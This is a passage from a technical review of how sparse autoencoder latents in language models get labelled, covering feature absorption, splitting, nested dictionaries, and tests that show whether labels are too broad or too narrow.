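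Chanin and colleagues show algebraically that absorption can lower the sparsity penalty at no cost in reconstruction. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length one. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the activation is $f_1$ for other S words and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short". A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

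| | Direction in the dictionary | Activation on other S words | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" latent | $f_1$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| "short" latent | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

For "short", the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The "short" latent supplies whatever part of $f_1$ the general latent leaves out. But the total activation on "short" is $2 - \delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ that of any other S word, the average sparsity penalty is proportional to

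$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". The reduction is small if "short" is rare, but it does not increase reconstruction error.

Shi and colleagues restate this result and point out its limits. It compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. It also lets directions have any length, whereas many SAEs fix the length at one. Fixing the length weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The total activation on "short" becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

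A small experiment suggests that training finds such solutions. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data built from four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

Letting the strength of the general feature vary produced partial absorption. The general latent had an activation of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. When both were present and the general feature was somewhat weaker than usual, the latent did not activate. Whether a weak activation such as 0.22 counts as an exception to the label therefore depends on the activation threshold.

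### Labels that need an "except" clause

An accurate label for latent 6510 would have to include something like "starts with S, except 'short'". An explainer given only activating examples can't infer the exception, because "short" is never among them. Knowing English spelling doesn't help either, since "short" starts with S just as "shirt" does.

Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The label "female words", which suited the first latent, was too broad for the second.

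Absorption may barely affect a label's overall score. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of S words and fails on an arbitrary 5%. If it fires on nothing else, the label has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.97. Yet the label may be wrong every time an absorbed word appears. If "short" is absorbed in this way, someone using the latent to find S words would miss every use of "short", rather than a random 5% of all S words.

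Absorption creates exceptions to the general label, but the absorbing latent's label can still be exact. Latent 1085 contributes "starts with S" information to the reconstruction, yet "the word 'short'" may perfectly describe the inputs that activate it.

### Meaningful and arbitrary splits

Some splits, though not all, follow a boundary that a phrase can describe, as with the lowercase and uppercase latents for "L" and the base64 latents for letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues explain the base64 split by how text is tokenized. Two digits in a row would usually form one token, so the token after a single digit is unlikely to be another digit. The digit latent makes the model less likely to predict a digit next, so the split matches a difference the model can use.

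Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clusters of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. The training objective can therefore reward splitting even when there are no finer features to discover.

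The same researchers found something similar in GPT-2 small. Information about which of two positions a name occupied was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no apparent theme. If ten such latents divided a concept equally, the concept's name would have a precision of 0.1 as a label for each, and no narrower phrase would be available to replace it.

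It is difficult to prove that a split is arbitrary, because failing to think of a phrase that describes it doesn't show that none exists. The latent for base64 that decodes to text, for example, seemed to follow no rule until someone decoded the strings. If a proposed phrase such as "lowercase" predicts which L words activate a latent, the boundary is real. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether the split latents have distinct effects in the model, but they found no study that had established this for the GPT-2 case.

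### Is any dictionary size the correct one?

If one dictionary size recovered the model's own units, its labels would set the right level of detail for everyone. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a less specific summary of them. On this view, the label "mathematics" summarises finer features, and the finest reliable labels are the correct ones.

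Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary could be both complete and made of indivisible parts in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They first added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same layer. A latent that improved the reconstruction captured information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse largely duplicated latents already there.

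A larger dictionary adds new latents as well as dividing old ones. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of them responded to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed inputs containing that phrase especially badly. Many latents in a larger dictionary therefore have no parent whose label they could inherit.

Next they trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary, to see whether those directions could be built from simpler parts. The latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

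Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it adds no new concept and no longer has separate latents for "blue" and "square". They conclude that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible units, and advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

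This is good evidence against treating the largest dictionary as the most correct, but weaker evidence about what the model's own units are. The simpler parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and Shi and colleagues note that the test used the dictionary's weights without checking activations. The study also covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. "Einstein" can still be an exact label, because a label has to match the inputs that activate the latent, whether or not the latent's direction can be divided.

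SAEs with small dictionaries can instead merge features that tend to occur together, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls hedging. If the merged latent fires when either feature is present, a label that names only one is too narrow. A smaller dictionary may avoid some absorption, but its general latents don't necessarily summarize a larger dictionary's specific latents cleanly.

### What nested dictionaries change

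Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. They trained one with 65,536 latents in five nested groups. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The training loss added up the errors from all five reconstructions.

A Matryoshka SAE can reduce the benefit of absorption. In an ordinary SAE, a "female words" latent can stay inactive on "Lily" because a "Lily" latent supplies the missing information. In a Matryoshka SAE, if the general latent is in the first group and the "Lily" latent is in a later one, the first reconstruction still lacks that information, which adds to the loss. This doesn't apply to two latents in the same group, so the design should reduce absorption but not rule it out.

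For Gemma-2-2B, at an average of 40 active latents per token, the results compare with those of BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. "Starts with S" is probably a much better label for its main S latent, though the test covers only first letters.

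Automated interpretability scores hardly reflected this improvement. When Bussmann and colleagues had a language model write and test labels for 1,000 latents, the two designs scored about the same despite the tenfold difference in absorption. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of a wider comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents raised these scores for every design but made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. A higher score at a larger dictionary size therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels have fewer exceptions.

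*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested training does not fully resolve the faults of SAEs and proposes further training to reduce redundancy. Shi and colleagues add that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it. Nesting still helps with labelling, because "mathematics" and "algebra" can both be accurate labels in the same dictionary, each attached to its own latent.

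### What to record alongside the phrase

The right phrase for a latent depends on the dictionary, so a label should come with the model, the layer, the number of latents and the L0. Without these details, "mathematics" could describe a latent that fires on all mathematical text or on only a fifth of it. If someone retrains the SAE at another size, the old labels are only suggestions until they are checked against the new latents.

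A label should also mention the sibling latents that cover the rest of its apparent meaning. What this adds depends on the kind of split:

| Case | Possible label |
|---|---|
| meaningful split | algebra; other latents cover geometry and statistics |
| absorption | starts with S, except "short", where latent 1085 fires |
| split with no known rule | name's position; one of at least ten latents that divide these cases |

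The label for the unexplained split is less satisfying than a confident phrase, but from it the reader knows not to expect the latent to fire on every case.

Comparing directions is a quick way to find siblings, but it can miss the ones that matter most. Leask and colleagues treated latents as related above a cosine similarity of 0.7 in GPT-2 and 0.4 in Gemma Scope. Latent 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so a search for similar directions would probably miss it. A more direct method is to collect inputs that fit the label but don't activate the latent, then list the other latents that activate on them. For latent 6510, this would find latent 1085 if the inputs included "short".

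## Why do labels come out too broad, and what exposes it?

The explainer usually gets only passages that activate the unit, which aren't enough to determine whether "the word 'stop'" or "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is the right label. It has to guess, and several aspects of the pipeline make it more likely to choose the broader label.

### How a label loses its conditions

Paulo and colleagues asked their explainer for a concise description of the patterns in the passages and advised against listing important tokens. These instructions make labels easier to read, but a condition on the context takes extra words, so it is an obvious thing to leave out.

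One of the resulting labels, for a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9b, described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The latent fires, for example, on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento". The label had a fuzzing score of 0.90, so it named roughly the right tokens. Its detection score was only 0.43, partly because the scorer also accepted passages with similar verbs where the latent did not fire. Paulo and colleagues call this label too vague about the context.

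Sometimes a label is too broad because the passages given to the explainer leave out the condition that limits when the latent fires. Each passage in this pipeline is 32 tokens long, and Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on longer contexts. Suppose a latent fires on dates, but only in contracts. If the 32 tokens around each date contain no legal language, the explainer has no basis for a narrower label than "dates".

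Weak activations can also hide a pattern. For one latent, the explainer was given passages from the whole activation range and wrote a label about words near prepositions, articles and expressions of possession or quantity. That label's detection accuracy was 0.54, close to guessing. When the explainer was given only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote a label about food, often leftovers, and accuracy rose to 0.89.

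Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily produce better labels. Before asking for a label, EleutherAI had its explainer list interesting tokens, describe what the passages shared and list the tokens that the latent promotes in the model's next prediction. The explainer tended to fix on irrelevant details and produce vaguer labels. EleutherAI suggests that the explainer's size or compression may be the cause. In later tests by Paulo and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the scores. Median detection was 0.73 with it and 0.74 without. Those tests used randomly chosen inactive passages, so they could easily have missed a loss of precision.

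### Why random passages rarely reveal the error

Suppose a label fits 1% of inputs and the unit fires on a tenth of those and nowhere else. The label's precision is 0.1. A counterexample is an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit, and 0.9% of all inputs are counterexamples. In general, if a label fits a share $b$ of inputs and has precision $p$, and the unit fires only on inputs that fit, the share of counterexamples among inactive inputs is

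$$c = \frac{b(1-p)}{1-bp}$$

and the chance that $n$ random inactive inputs contain at least one is $1-(1-c)^n$. For this label, $c$ is about 0.009, so 20 random inactive inputs contain a counterexample only about 17% of the time. It would take about 330 to raise the chance to 95%.

The chance depends heavily on how common the label's inputs are. These figures keep label precision at 0.1:

| Share of inputs that fit the label | Chance with 20 inactive inputs | Chance with 100 inactive inputs |
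|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 17% | 60% |
| 10% | 85% | over 99% |

Random passages can therefore show that a label about linking verbs is too broad, since it fits much of English text, but they are much less likely to show this for the label "the word 'stop'".

A test can overstate a label's precision even when it finds a counterexample. The detection test in EleutherAI's blog post used 50 activating passages and 20 random inactive ones for each latent. If the label with a true precision of 0.1 fits all 50 activating passages and one of the inactive ones, its measured precision is 50/51, or 0.98. The measured value is so high because activating passages make up most of the sample but only 0.1% of ordinary text.

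Paulo and colleagues make the same point about context. Most of their latents fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage is unlikely to contain the relevant token. Without that token, the passage can't show whether a latent responds to it everywhere or only in certain contexts.

Fuzzing has a similar gap because its wrong marks fall on randomly chosen inactive tokens within activating passages. For the "stop" unit, these are nearly always words other than "stop", so a scorer with the broad label can correctly reject them without any information about "don't". To create harder cases, EleutherAI suggests replacing an active token with an inactive synonym or rewriting the context around it.

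### Choosing passages that nearly fit

A more efficient test uses hard negatives from neighbouring latents, such as geometry passages for a latent that fires on algebra. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare the latent's decoder direction with those of the other latents, using cosine similarity.
2. Take passages that activate its nearest neighbours.
3. Discard any that also activate the latent under test.
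4. Mix the rest with activating passages and have the scorer classify them from the label.

If the scorer accepts many of the neighbours' passages, the label is probably too broad. The third step is necessary because similar latents can fire on the same text. EleutherAI tried a version of this test but put the results in an appendix because its method didn't fully account for latents that fire together. Paulo and colleagues also propose drawing counterexamples from neighbours. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels couldn't be used to distinguish between highly similar latents.

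Absorbing latents may not be among the nearest neighbours, in which case their passages never enter the test.

Another approach, suggested by EleutherAI, is to rank passages by their similarity to the label with a text-embedding model and use the highest-ranked ones that don't activate the unit as hard negatives. Paulo and colleagues already rank passages this way in a scoring method of their own, but they choose the inactive passages at random. A passage can be close to a label in topic without fitting it, so someone still has to check that the label applies before counting the passage against the label's precision.

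*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by asking people to use them to tell similar texts apart. Each person saw a latent's label and two semantically similar texts, one that strongly activated the latent and one that didn't activate it at all, and chose which was more likely to activate it. Three people judged 50 latents each. The baselines included labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the units of language models.

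| Label written by | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default explainer | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

Readers would score 25 by guessing. If they guessed whenever a label fitted both texts equally well or fitted neither, the default labels separated the two texts for only about a quarter of the latents. Labels that are too broad would fail this way, though some of the failures may come from labels that were too narrow or wrong.

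### Writing new texts from the label

In a generation test, a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the score is the share of them that activate the unit. The test doesn't need a collection of hard negatives, and it estimates label precision directly, provided the texts fit the label and resemble the inputs that matter to the user.

EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 labels from a GPT-2 SAE with 131,000 latents. For a significant fraction of the labels, the model failed to write sentences that activated the corresponding latent. EleutherAI suggests that the model may have written poor texts or that the labels may have left out essential context.

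The test can also be too lenient. Given the label "the word 'stop'", a model might write "The bus stop is closed", which shows that the label is too broad. But if it writes "Don't stop now" ten times, the label gets a perfect score. Asking directly for near misses is harder, because, as EleutherAI notes, language models can't reliably write texts that almost contain a concept.

He et al. used text generation both to train an explainer and to test it. SAEExplainer is a language model that receives a latent's direction and writes a label for it. It first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand further latents, and another model wrote four texts from each label. A label's score was the latent's strongest activation on any of its four texts. Training rewarded the highest-scoring label over a plausible but lower-scoring one, and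 a second round repeated the process.

Two of their examples show how a reasonable label can fail this test:

- A latent in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9b had a Neuronpedia label about coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions. A text about an HTML template produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and parts of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5. The highest value in Neuronpedia's records was 80.6.
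- For a latent in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8b, GPT-5 had written a label about third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". A sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced zero. SAEExplainer's label described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing such titles produced 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

Dart code fits the first original label and "Hates" fits the second, so the explainer's categories contained the activating inputs but were far too large. The new labels may still be inexact. The second text contained both the word "Hates" and film titles, so we can't tell from it whether the latent needs both. Testing the latent on sentences such as "She hates Mondays" and on a list of other film titles would help settle this.

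For the overall comparison, He and colleagues tested 300 new latents in each of six layers. A model wrote ten sentences from each label, and a sentence counted as a success if its activation exceeded half the latent's recorded maximum. The average success rates were:

| Model and layer | Default label | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9b, layer 20 | 21% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
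| Gemma 2 9b, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8b, layer 15 | 34% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8b, layer 25 | 28% | 47% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27b, layer 10 | 38% | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27b, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

SAEExplainer did best in every layer, but its lead over Claude and GPT-5 on Llama was small. He and colleagues also report GPT-5's layer 15 score as 54.5% in one place and 52.5% in another. The comparison somewhat favours SAEExplainer because it trained on a very similar task, although the training and test prompts were different. Its lead in the test with human readers is evidence that depends less on that training.

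A text that activated the latent weakly counted as a failure, so these success rates do not measure label precision at a threshold of zero. The recorded maximum is also an uncertain reference point, because the Dart and "Hates" texts exceeded it by a wide margin.

Another of their measures, the input score, is much easier to pass. A model writes five texts that fit the label and five that are completely unrelated to it, and the label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. If none of the unrelated texts activate the latent, the label passes even if only one of the other five does. The default labels for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9b passed this test for 70% of latents, but only 28% of their sentences passed the stricter test.

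### Error margins from an image search

Dalal and colleagues tested labels with a search engine instead of a text generator. They searched Google Images for each label and measured how many of the resulting images activated the neuron. They then focused on labels with a precision above 80% on those images, so their main results leave out the broadest labels.

They use "error margin" for a different number, the share of images without the concept that still activate the neuron above a given threshold. A large error margin mainly indicates that a label is too narrow.

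They also tested requiring several neurons with related labels to be active at once. Each of three skyscraper neurons alone activated on 94% to 99% of skyscraper images and on 52% to 70% of other images. All three activated together on 95% of skyscraper images and 29% of others. Adding a fourth neuron reduced these shares to 81% and 13%. Requiring more neurons makes "skyscraper" a better description of what activates the group, but it also makes the label broader relative to the group, because more skyscraper images fail to activate it.

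Error margins don't always hold for new images. Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, and paid people to complete the annotations. The "buffet" neuron was active above 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of the Google images without a buffet, but on 25.8% of the ADE20K images without one. For a pair of "building" neurons, the corresponding share fell from 12.3% to 5.2%. A precision estimate from one set of search results could also change on new images.

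### Is the label broad, or is the latent unreliable?

A low score in a generation test can come from a label that is too broad or from a latent that misses some cases of its own concept.

Tian and colleagues' feature sensitivity test separates these causes by leaving out the label. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating passages, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured the share that activated the latent. In early trials, they also included automated descriptions in the prompt, but the resulting texts were less likely to activate the latent. Based on the samples they inspected, they believe some descriptions were too general and imprecise.

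Comparing the two kinds of generated text helps to locate the fault:

| Texts written from the label | Texts written from the examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| few activate | most activate | the label is too broad or wrong |
| few activate | few activate | the latent is unreliable, or has a condition nobody has noticed |
| most activate | few activate | the label names a part of the concept that the latent covers reliably |
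| most activate | most activate | no sign of either problem |

The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how much of the failure comes from the label. Let $q$ be the share of label-based texts that genuinely resemble the activating examples, and $s$ the latent's sensitivity. If the latent never fires on the remaining texts, the expected score of the generation test is

$$g = q \times s$$

If $g$ is 0.3 and sensitivity is 0.9, only a third of the label-based texts resemble the examples, so the label is probably at fault. If sensitivity is 0.35 instead, about 86% resemble them, and the latent is the main problem. Ten texts are too few to measure sensitivity precisely, because a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.5 activates on three or fewer of ten texts about one time in six.

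Even latents that look easy to interpret can have low sensitivity. Of the 1,347 latents with high automated interpretability scores, 23 fired on at most a fifth of the new texts. To check that the new texts resembled the activating examples, Tian and colleagues showed people a latent's examples alongside a new text. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

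But human judges can miss the same hidden condition as the language model. The base64 latent that Bricken and colleagues described responds mostly to strings that decode to ordinary text. A language model could easily write random base64 strings instead, and most people couldn't tell them from the examples. The latent would then get a low sensitivity score even if it fired on every string that met its real condition.

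Average sensitivity was still high in the larger Gemma Scope SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Unreliable latents alone therefore seem unlikely to explain why most sentences failed for the default labels in the tests by He and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because Tian and colleagues counted any activation as a success, while He and colleagues required half the maximum. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing when their examples were shortened, which removed 79% of latents from the largest dictionaries. The excluded latents would include many that depend on distant context and are therefore likely to get a broad label.

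Results from He et al. give better evidence that labels matter. In layer 31 of Gemma 2 9b, the success rate rose from 28% with the default labels to 55% with SAEExplainer's. The latents and threshold were the same, so the difference must come from the labels. The latents could still cause some of the remaining failures.

### Latents that drop out under paraphrase

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one mechanical reason for unreliable latents in TopK SAEs. These SAEs score every latent on an input and keep only the $k$ highest-scoring ones active. A small change in wording can turn off a latent that was just above the cutoff, just because other latents now score higher.

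They measured how often latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the average rate in GPT-2 fell from 0.645 when 32 latents were allowed to be active ($k = 32$) to 0.497 when 128 were ($k = 128$). Changing the dictionary's width made little difference. The latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest above it less than 1%. One latent ranked 128th of the 128 allowed fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

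Changing the training method to keep active latents ranked above competing ones raised sensitivity for rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 on a separate set of texts. The change made almost no difference in Gemma-2-9B, where fewer inputs had latents with nearly equal scores at the cutoff.

These results conflict with Tian and colleagues' findings that sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries and higher when more latents were active. The two tests differ in ways that might explain this. Tian and colleagues started mostly from a latent's strongest examples, where its activation is less likely to be near a cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues included weak activations and averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text before applying the SAE. Until someone runs both tests on the same dictionaries, we can't safely infer how reliable a particular latent is from width or $k$.

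Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can also change the words that a latent responds to. If "don't stop" becomes "keep going", the "stop" latent should no longer activate. This would count as a failure on the paraphrase test, even though the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would still be exact.

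## Why do labels come out too narrow, and what exposes it?

Explainers often write a label from the passages that activate a unit most strongly, and those passages may not represent the rest. The invented unit fires on 500 recipes, 300 court rulings and 200 weather reports. If the recipes activate it most strongly, the 40 strongest passages will all be recipes, and the explainer will have no reason to write anything except "recipes", a label with a recall of 0.5. Forty passages drawn at random from all 1,000 would include about 20 recipes, 12 rulings and 8 weather reports.

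The explainer's instructions can narrow a label further. Paulo and colleagues told their explainer that it didn't need to mention uninformative examples and shouldn't list possible interpretations. These instructions keep labels short, but an explainer that finds a pattern in 32 of 40 passages could omit the other eight as uninformative, even if they come from a second mode.

### Strongest passages or the whole range

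EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing the passages used to label GPT-2 latents. Some explainers received only the 10, 20 or 40 passages that activated the latent most strongly, others a sample from the top 200, and others a sample from all activating passages. Labels written from only the strongest passages did worse on detection and fuzzing than labels written from samples of all activating passages.

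Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison for latents in Gemma 2 9b. They tested each label on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten active passages from each decile of activation strength. The median scores were:

| Passages given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| random sample of all active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
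| sample from every part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels assigned to the wrong latents scored 0.51 on all three tests. The embedding score, which ranks passages by their similarity to the label, favoured the strongest passages, perhaps because they produce short, concrete phrases that closely resemble some of the text.

The differences are small partly because these scores combine two opposite effects. Labels from the strongest passages were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the active ones, especially in the weakest deciles. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive passages rejected. A label could therefore lose 0.20 in recall, gain 0.14 in the share rejected, and be only 0.03 less accurate.

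The effect on a single latent can be much larger. The explainer's label for one latent was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, when it was given only the strongest passages. When it was given passages from the whole range, its label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Wide sampling can also make a label worse, as it did for the food latent whose pattern was clear only in its strongest passages.

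Showing the explainer more passages raised median detection slightly, from 0.71 with 10 passages to 0.74 with 40, but the median fell to 0.73 with 60.

### One neuron on several datasets

Even the passages that activate a neuron most strongly depend on the text collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an earlier language model from Google. BERT can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, each of which they treated as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels.

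Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection described here. The Quora sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten strongest sentences, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Across the four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

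It would be natural to conclude that neuron 221 has three modes, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns just as often when they replaced neurons with random directions. They trace the illusion to three causes:

- Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the strongest sentences in one collection can differ completely from those in another.
- Sentences with similar content lie close together within a region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic.
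- People sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and the annotators differed widely in how many they found.

Some patterns held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. That is far above chance, so BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning. However, looking at the ten sentences with the strongest activation is a poor way to find them.

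### What later work changed

Later tests are better at separating meaningful units from random ones. Paulo and colleagues ran their pipeline on an SAE with random weights, and its labels had median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. Labels for a trained SAE scored about 0.76 and 0.74. Predicting activity on further passages is a harder test than finding a theme in ten sentences, though these scores don't directly overturn the BERT result, which concerned a different model.

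The choice of text also seems to matter less for average scores. Median detection was 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Both are large, general text collections, much more varied than a set of Quora questions. Similar averages don't show that a label written from one collection has high recall on the other, because the same latent could receive a different label from each.

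The collection also affects which latents get a label at all. In the SAE with 131,000 latents, the share that never fired fell from 15% on the RedPajama sample to 1% on the Pile. Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to test interpretations on several datasets is still good, and it can apply to different kinds of input too. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires on pictures of the bridge, so the label "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" would be too narrow.

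### Collecting the misses

Detection can expose a narrow label if the test includes active passages of every strength:

1. Choose a threshold for counting the unit as active, then record its activations on text that the explainer hasn't seen, ideally from more than one collection.
2. Sort the active passages by strength into ten bands of equal size and draw ten passages from each.
3. Mix these with inactive passages, and ask the scorer which ones fit the label.
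4. Calculate recall for each band and for all the active passages together.
5. Collect the active passages that the scorer rejected, and mark the tokens on which the unit fired.

Because the bands are equal in size, the average of their recalls estimates the label's recall at the chosen threshold. A test that uses only the strongest passages can't estimate that recall. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the common practice of asking people whether a unit's top inputs fit the label measures recall only for those inputs.

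A hundred active passages are enough to reveal a large missing mode but may not reveal a small one. It usually takes several misses of the same kind to recognise a mode, so the table also gives the chance of drawing at least three, assuming random sampling:

| Mode's share of active passages | At least one in the sample | At least three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 99% | 88% |
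| 2% | 87% | 32% |
| 1% | 63% | 8% |

Some apparent misses will be the scorer's mistakes. For example, the scorer rejected "This is needed because Magento" for the label about verbs that link a subject to additional information, although the label arguably fits. Someone should therefore reread the misses before changing the label.

### Reading the misses

A graded scale is more useful here than a yes-or-no answer because it shows how far a passage is from the label. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a label matched the text that activated a latent. A score of 3 meant the label cleanly identified the activating text, 2 meant it loosely matched that text or matched nearby text, 1 meant it was only vaguely related or matched a more distant part of the passage, and 0 meant it was irrelevant.

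If the misses form a cluster related to the label, the label probably needs to be wider. For example, if the label is "'stop' after 'don't'" and the misses all contain "won't stop", adding "or 'won't'" would fix the problem. The new label then needs its own precision test.

A cluster of misses with no apparent connection to the label suggests another mode. If the label is "recipes" and many of the misses are court rulings, adding "court rulings" as a separate item is better than looking for an umbrella term.

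The buffer latent may respond to several unrelated topics or to the letters "buff", which its inputs share. The latent that may respond to the letters "ib" is similarly ambiguous. If passages containing "buffet" or "rebuff" also activated the buffer latent, a label about spelling would be better than a list of topics.

Misses that form no cluster may be noise, or they may share an unnoticed pattern. Noise can arise in a TopK SAE, for example, where a latent may fire weakly just because few other latents scored higher on that input. Comparing the misses by spelling, position in the text, preceding word and likely next words before dismissing them as noise may reveal a pattern. A search for shared topics could easily miss the pattern in a latent that Paulo and colleagues describe, which had no simple interpretation in terms of its inputs but fired where the next word was likely to concern reputation.

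### Should a label cover weak activations?

The activations a label misses are often the weakest ones, and researchers disagree about how much these mean. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, argue that many latents are interpretable only when they fire strongly. One of their example latents fires inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code, in the top seven deciles of its activations, but in a wider range of text that isn't code in the lower deciles.

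For such a latent, recall depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the label "Python docstrings" fits every passage in the top seven deciles and none in the bottom three. Its recall is 0.7 if any activity counts, and 1.0 if the threshold excludes those bottom three. One threshold won't suit every unit, as Oikarinen and colleagues found with neurons. A threshold that removes noise from one unit could hide a real mode in another.

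Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether weak activations have a recognisable pattern. They showed a judge five passages, four that activated a latent at a similar strength and one that didn't activate it. The judge had to find the odd one out without seeing a label.

The human judges, the researchers themselves, were right 65% of the time across 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. Guessing would give 20%. Their accuracy was 78% in the highest deciles. In the lowest decile, it was up to 20% lower than in the highest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lowest decile.

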